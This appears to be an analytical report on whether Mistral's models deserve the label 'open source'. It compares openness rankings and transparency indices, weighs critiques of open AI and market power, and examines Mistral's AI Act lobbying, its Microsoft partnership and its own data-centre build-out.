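Liesenfeld also accused Mistral of ignoring principles it had publicly supported, pointing out that it had recently signed an OSI letter championing open data as a European value. He argued that Mistral takes attention away from smaller, more open projects such as Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative that ranks second in the index.

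The index supports the claim that Large 3's data is undisclosed, but Liesenfeld offers no figures on whether Mistral diverts funding or users from Apertus.

A graded score can't establish by itself that a model is wrongly labelled open source. Somebody has to decide how many points, or which parts, a model needs before its maker may call it that. Liesenfeld makes documented data essential. That choice is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the scoring system, since OpenChat came near the top of his earlier ranking without any documented data.

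### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, measures how much companies disclose, whether or not they publish weights. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in May 2024, scored 14 developers on 100 indicators, including whether a company reveals the wages it pays to data workers. Mistral got 55, against an average of 58.

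Mistral scored 18 in the newest edition, from December 2025. Stanford (2025) reports that the average score fell to 40, that Meta's fell from 60 to 31, and that individual companies have become significantly less transparent.

That conclusion needs some care because the test changed between the two editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. A company could therefore have lost points even if it disclosed the same things in both years. The 2025 index also covered a different group of companies, four of them scored for the first time.

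Still, a harder test alone probably does not explain Mistral's result. Its score fell by 37 points while the average fell by 18, taking Mistral from just below average to less than half the average. Its score may also have fallen because it did not fill in its own report. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports, while the Stanford team prepared those for Mistral and five others.

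Stanford's score of 18 is for Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not published, not for Large 3 or any of the Apache 2.0 models. It reflects Mistral's practices as a company more than the openness of those other models.

Mistral's disclosure habits on data seem to be the same for both kinds of model. Stanford CRFM gave Mistral zero on all 20 indicators about training data, and on the next six, which cover computing power, hardware and energy. One of the data indicators uses the OSAID's criteria and requires lists of the public and obtainable training data. The report quotes a Mistral help page which says that some of what the company needs to produce both its "Open-Source models" and its optimised ones remains proprietary, including "the training logic for models and the datasets used in training". Mistral therefore confirms the omissions its critics complain about, but still calls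 the models open source, which those critics dispute.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised the first edition of Stanford's index for not opening individual data points to scrutiny. Stanford's 2025 reports partly address this criticism by giving the score, evidence and reasoning for each indicator.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores openness on a simpler scale. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a score out of 100:

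- up to 6 points for availability, split between access to the weights and the licence
- up to 6 points for data, split between access and licence, averaging the data for pre-training and post-training
- up to 6 points for methodology, split between how much the developer explains and what training code it releases

Apertus, K2 and Ai2's Olmo models scored highest on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* in December 2026, with 89. The lowest-scoring models, including OpenAI's o3, got 6. None of the 15 highest-scoring models came from Mistral.

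Large 3 would score roughly 39 on the published scale. It would get 7 of 18 points: all 6 for availability, none for data, and 1 for disclosing its architecture. More credit for its technical documentation could raise the score somewhat. Large 4 would score about 33 on the same basis, because its licence has restrictions that rule out the top mark. These are estimates, not scores that Artificial Analysis assigned.

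Weights and a permissive licence are worth a third of the total on this scale, even if the developer discloses nothing else. A closed model with an ordinary API gets 2 points for availability, or 11 out of 100. Mistral benefits more from the credit for weights and licence than it would under Stanford's system, where most of the questions about data and computing power don't depend on whether anyone can download the model.

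### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | What it compares | Mistral model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud ranking | 14 parts of a release | Mistral 7B-Instruct | 5.5 of 14; median 5.5 |
| European index | Similar parts, with a stricter licence test | Large 3 | About 90th to 101st of 123 |
| Stanford index, 2025 | Company disclosure, for open and closed models | Medium 3 | 18 of 100; average 40 |
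| Artificial Analysis | Weights, licence, data and methodology | Large 3 | Roughly 39 of 100, estimated; top score 89 |

These results can't be compared directly, since each measure has its own scale and they don't all cover the same Mistral model. They also rank the companies differently. Mistral 7B-Instruct beats Llama 3 by 3 points in the Radboud ranking, partly because Meta's licence earns no points and access to its weights is only partly open. In the European index, Large 3 ranks below Llama 4 but above Llama 3.3. Stanford puts Meta 13 points ahead of Mistral. The licence matters more to someone choosing a model to run commercially, while Stanford's scores are more useful for investigating a company's practices.

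But Mistral gets little or nothing wherever these measures test for training data. That is common among well-known open-weight developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. Its introduction also praises the Swiss consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a publicly funded project with 70 billion parameters. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and comes from a company that depends on sales.

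## What openness leaves unchanged in the AI market

Definitions and rankings measure what a developer publishes. Another criticism is that even a complete release may not change who can afford to build AI or who profits from it. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) make this argument about the whole industry in *Open (For Business)*, and it would still apply to Mistral if the company published all its training data and code.

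### The argument

Widder and colleagues accept that open AI can benefit outsiders by letting them inspect a system (transparency), put it to their own uses (reusability) and build on it, for example by fine-tuning (extensibility). But they argue that these benefits do not give anyone the expensive resources needed to build a large model from scratch or run it for the public. They take no position on whether openness is good or bad in general.

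Computing power is the most expensive input. Training needs thousands of specialised chips, and running a popular model can cost even more. The paper cites a rough estimate that ChatGPT used more computing power every week than training GPT-4 had taken. Few organisations own that much hardware, so most rent it from a large cloud company. Much of the software that gets the best performance out of the chips is also tied to a particular manufacturer. Nvidia's proprietary CUDA system, for example, supports only Nvidia's chips.

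Even when training data is free, it takes a lot of work to make it usable. BigScience built the training set for its open model BLOOM from 498 datasets and had people filter out spam and other noise by hand. Developers also need workers to label examples and rate a model's answers, often for low pay. Widder and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose anything about this work, and that critics seldom treat this lack of disclosure as a lack of openness. For example, neither the OSAID nor the Radboud ranking has a requirement on working conditions.

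Big companies can also profit from what they give away. Meta released PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that its popularity made outside work easier to integrate into Meta's products. Developers who fine-tune a big company's model, producing what the paper calls "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", do some of that company's product development for free.

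Finally, companies use the language of openness to influence regulation. Google, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub and a software trade group warned that the AI Act would harm open source development. Widder and colleagues find this odd, because the documentation and risk assessments that the Act required overlap with the transparency that open source is supposed to provide.

The paper shows who holds these resources much more convincingly than it shows how openness affects competition. Its evidence on competition is mostly case histories, some of which can be read either way. IBM invested $1 billion in the open-source operating system Linux in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft. Though self-interested, the investment helped a rival to a dominant company. A start-up that gives away weights to compete with OpenAI could have a similar effect.

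### What it can show about Mistral

*Open (For Business)* does not mention Mistral, even in its references. It came out on 16 August 2023, six weeks before Mistral 7B. Its sharpest remarks about labelling, on "borderline dishonest claims of 'openness'", lead into a discussion of Meta's LLaMA-2. The paper can suggest what to look for in Mistral's conduct, but it isn't evidence of anything Mistral did.

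The three researchers published a revised version in *Nature* in November 2024, under the title *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. This version does discuss Mistral. It reports that Mistral reached customers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and declined to disclose even the size of its training data, citing the "highly competitive nature of the field".

The second point helps explain Mistral's zeros for data disclosure in Stanford's index. Copyright and privacy law can hardly justify hiding a dataset's size, and Mistral itself gave a commercial reason for doing so.

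But the *Nature* article uses the word "openwashing" in a passage that names Meta's LLaMA-3, and does not accuse Mistral of it. Someone could reasonably apply the same reasoning to Mistral, whose data is also secret, but would have to make that case separately, especially as Mistral's Apache 2.0 licence is more permissive than Meta's.

### The AI Act campaign and the Microsoft deal

Mistral's conduct between November 2023 and February 2024 is the best test of whether it used openness to shape regulation.

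EU negotiators were then deciding whether the AI Act should impose binding duties on foundation models, the general models that other companies build applications on. Mistral opposed such duties. Mensch argued publicly that the Act should regulate applications, as product safety law does, and that companies building applications would then demand the necessary assurances from model developers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also campaigned against strict rules. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The final compromise in December kept binding duties but partially exempted open-source models.

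On 26 February 2024, Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership that gave Mistral access to Azure's infrastructure for developing and running its models, and a way to reach customers worldwide. Mistral released its closed flagship model, Mistral Large, the same day and sold it through Azure. Microsoft also invested €15 million, according to The Verge's *Microsoft’s Mistral deal beefs up Azure without spurning OpenAI*.

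Some politicians felt deceived, including Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. She said that regulators had been played, because they had heard a story about protecting European champions and one of those champions had now teamed up with an American giant. ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned* describes unease about how much influence Microsoft would gain. The British competition authority also looked at the partnership and decided in May 2024 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation.

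The lobbying, the deal and the closed model are all documented. The claims that Mistral campaigned on Microsoft's behalf or hid a planned retreat from openness are inferred from the timing. Evidence that the two companies were already negotiating in November 2023 would make these claims much stronger, but a gap of about three months doesn't establish that they were.

Mistral also has a decent defence. It had said from the start that it would sell proprietary models, so Mistral Large was not a sudden reversal. A news report on techyes.pages.dev says that Mistral also offered the model on its own infrastructure in Europe, so Azure was not the only place to buy it. Microsoft's €15 million was less than 1% of Mistral's valuation of about €2 billion at the time. After the announcement, Mensch wrote on X that Mistral was still committed to open-weight models but had only about 1,500 of Nvidia's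 H100 chips. Mistral did release more models under Apache 2.0 that year, though it put its next flagship under a research licence.

A more solid criticism is that Mistral wanted lighter rules for foundation models in general, which would have helped closed models, including those of OpenAI and Google, as much as open ones. Mistral had presented itself as the open alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly", but the lighter rules it wanted would also have suited the oligopoly. That fits the pattern Widder and colleagues describe, whether or not Mistral sincerely believed that regulating applications was the better policy.

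### Open Future's reply

Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, largely agrees with the diagnosis. In its *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller write that openness can "both challenge and enable the concentration of power". But they reach a different conclusion about what to do next. They think any alternative to Big Tech must still be open, and that the EU should remove the obstacles that stop open projects from competing.

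They propose publicly funded computing power for open source AI research, so that researchers would not depend on the industry's generosity. They also propose data commons, which are shared collections with rules that protect the people who created the material and require AI developers to give something back.

Mistral satisfies little of this programme. It is a private company that does not release its training data, and its computers are not public infrastructure, even though its headquarters are in Europe. But Open Future did not single it out for criticism. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), which followed a discussion with the paper's authors, gives Llama 2 and Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, as its examples of open-washing.

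### What customers gain from the weights

A company that downloads a model's weights can keep using the model even if the developer raises prices, withdraws it or goes bankrupt. In June 2026, the United States paused foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that the decision made technological independence more urgent in Europe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral has pitched Large 4 to businesses with this concern.

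Even without access to a model's training data, a hospital can run the model on its own machines and avoid sending patient records to anyone. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) now sell a version of this together, in which customers run Mistral's models on Microsoft software with no outside connection. These customers depend less on Mistral but still depend on Microsoft.

The weights of a small model give users more independence than those of a large one. Stored at one byte per parameter, Mistral 7B takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. Large 4 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone require thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s. It uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all of them must be available in memory. The objection about computing costs is therefore weak for Mistral's small models but strong for its flagship. A hospital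 could easily afford the hardware for Mistral 7B, but many organisations that want to run Large 4 will have to rent the hardware.

A model's licence affects who customers can rent it from. Cloud companies can host an Apache 2.0 model and compete on price, but Large 4's licence restricts hosting businesses, which gives Mistral some control over the market for hosting that model.

A case history in *Open (For Business)* offers a reasonable argument for this restriction. MongoDB's open-source database became popular enough for Amazon to sell its own version as a cloud service, and MongoDB's leadership complained that cloud companies were taking all the value and giving nothing back. Large 4's licence protects Mistral from the same treatment, though it also makes the model less open by the OSI's standard.

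### Mistral's own computing power

The strongest evidence against the dependence argument is that Mistral has started building its own data centres. According to the timeline on its product page, Mistral made the decision in April 2025 and the first racks arrived in July. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* describes a data centre south of Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips, for customers who don't want to rely on American or Chinese clouds. That is twelve times as many chips as Mensch said Mistral had in February 2024, and they are a newer generation.

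Mistral has trained models at its 40-megawatt site in Bruyères-le-Châtel since early 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*. The company planned to open a 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis for running models in the third quarter of 2026, and to develop another in Sweden through 2027. Mistral says in *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) that Les Ulis will reduce supply risks by giving it "direct control over capacity".

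Mistral's relationship with Microsoft has also changed. In 2024 Mistral needed Azure's computers. Under the July 2026 agreement, Microsoft will spend billions of dollars on Mistral's infrastructure in Europe, and Azure customers will be able to use Mistral's data centres in France. Dastin reports that Microsoft did not acquire a new stake in the deal. Mistral is no longer limited to an American company's cloud for training and running its models.

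Most of the planned capacity does not exist yet, however. Mistral wants up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, and the two French sites come to 5% of that. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, Mistral hopes to finance the rest by having large companies pay now for computing power it will deliver later. The buyers commit for about five years with no early exit. The first five include the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in 2025. Stanciuc notes that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected customer. The deals also tie the buyers to Mistral, because they cannot withdraw the money they have committed even if they take the weights elsewhere.

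Mistral still depends on Microsoft to reach many customers. The two companies plan to sell to businesses together, with Microsoft's cloud credits among the incentives. Mensch said in their joint announcement that the partnership lets Mistral's models "reach enterprises and public institutions at global scale". The same announcement describes Mistral as "independent" and credits it with democratising AI through "open-source models".

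Mistral's dependence on Nvidia is deeper. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips. Its capacity for Microsoft will use thousands more. Nvidia is also an investor in Mistral. In October 2026 Mistral announced engineering tools that run on Nvidia's CUDA-X software, so it depends on Nvidia for more than hardware. Owning the building protects Mistral from a cloud company's price rises, but not from Nvidia's prices or from American limits on chip exports.

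Mistral's progress also came from money that few open-source developers can raise. Mistral announced a further €3 billion from investors, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Its open models probably helped to attract that money, but a university team that downloads Large 4's weights still has to find the chips to run them.
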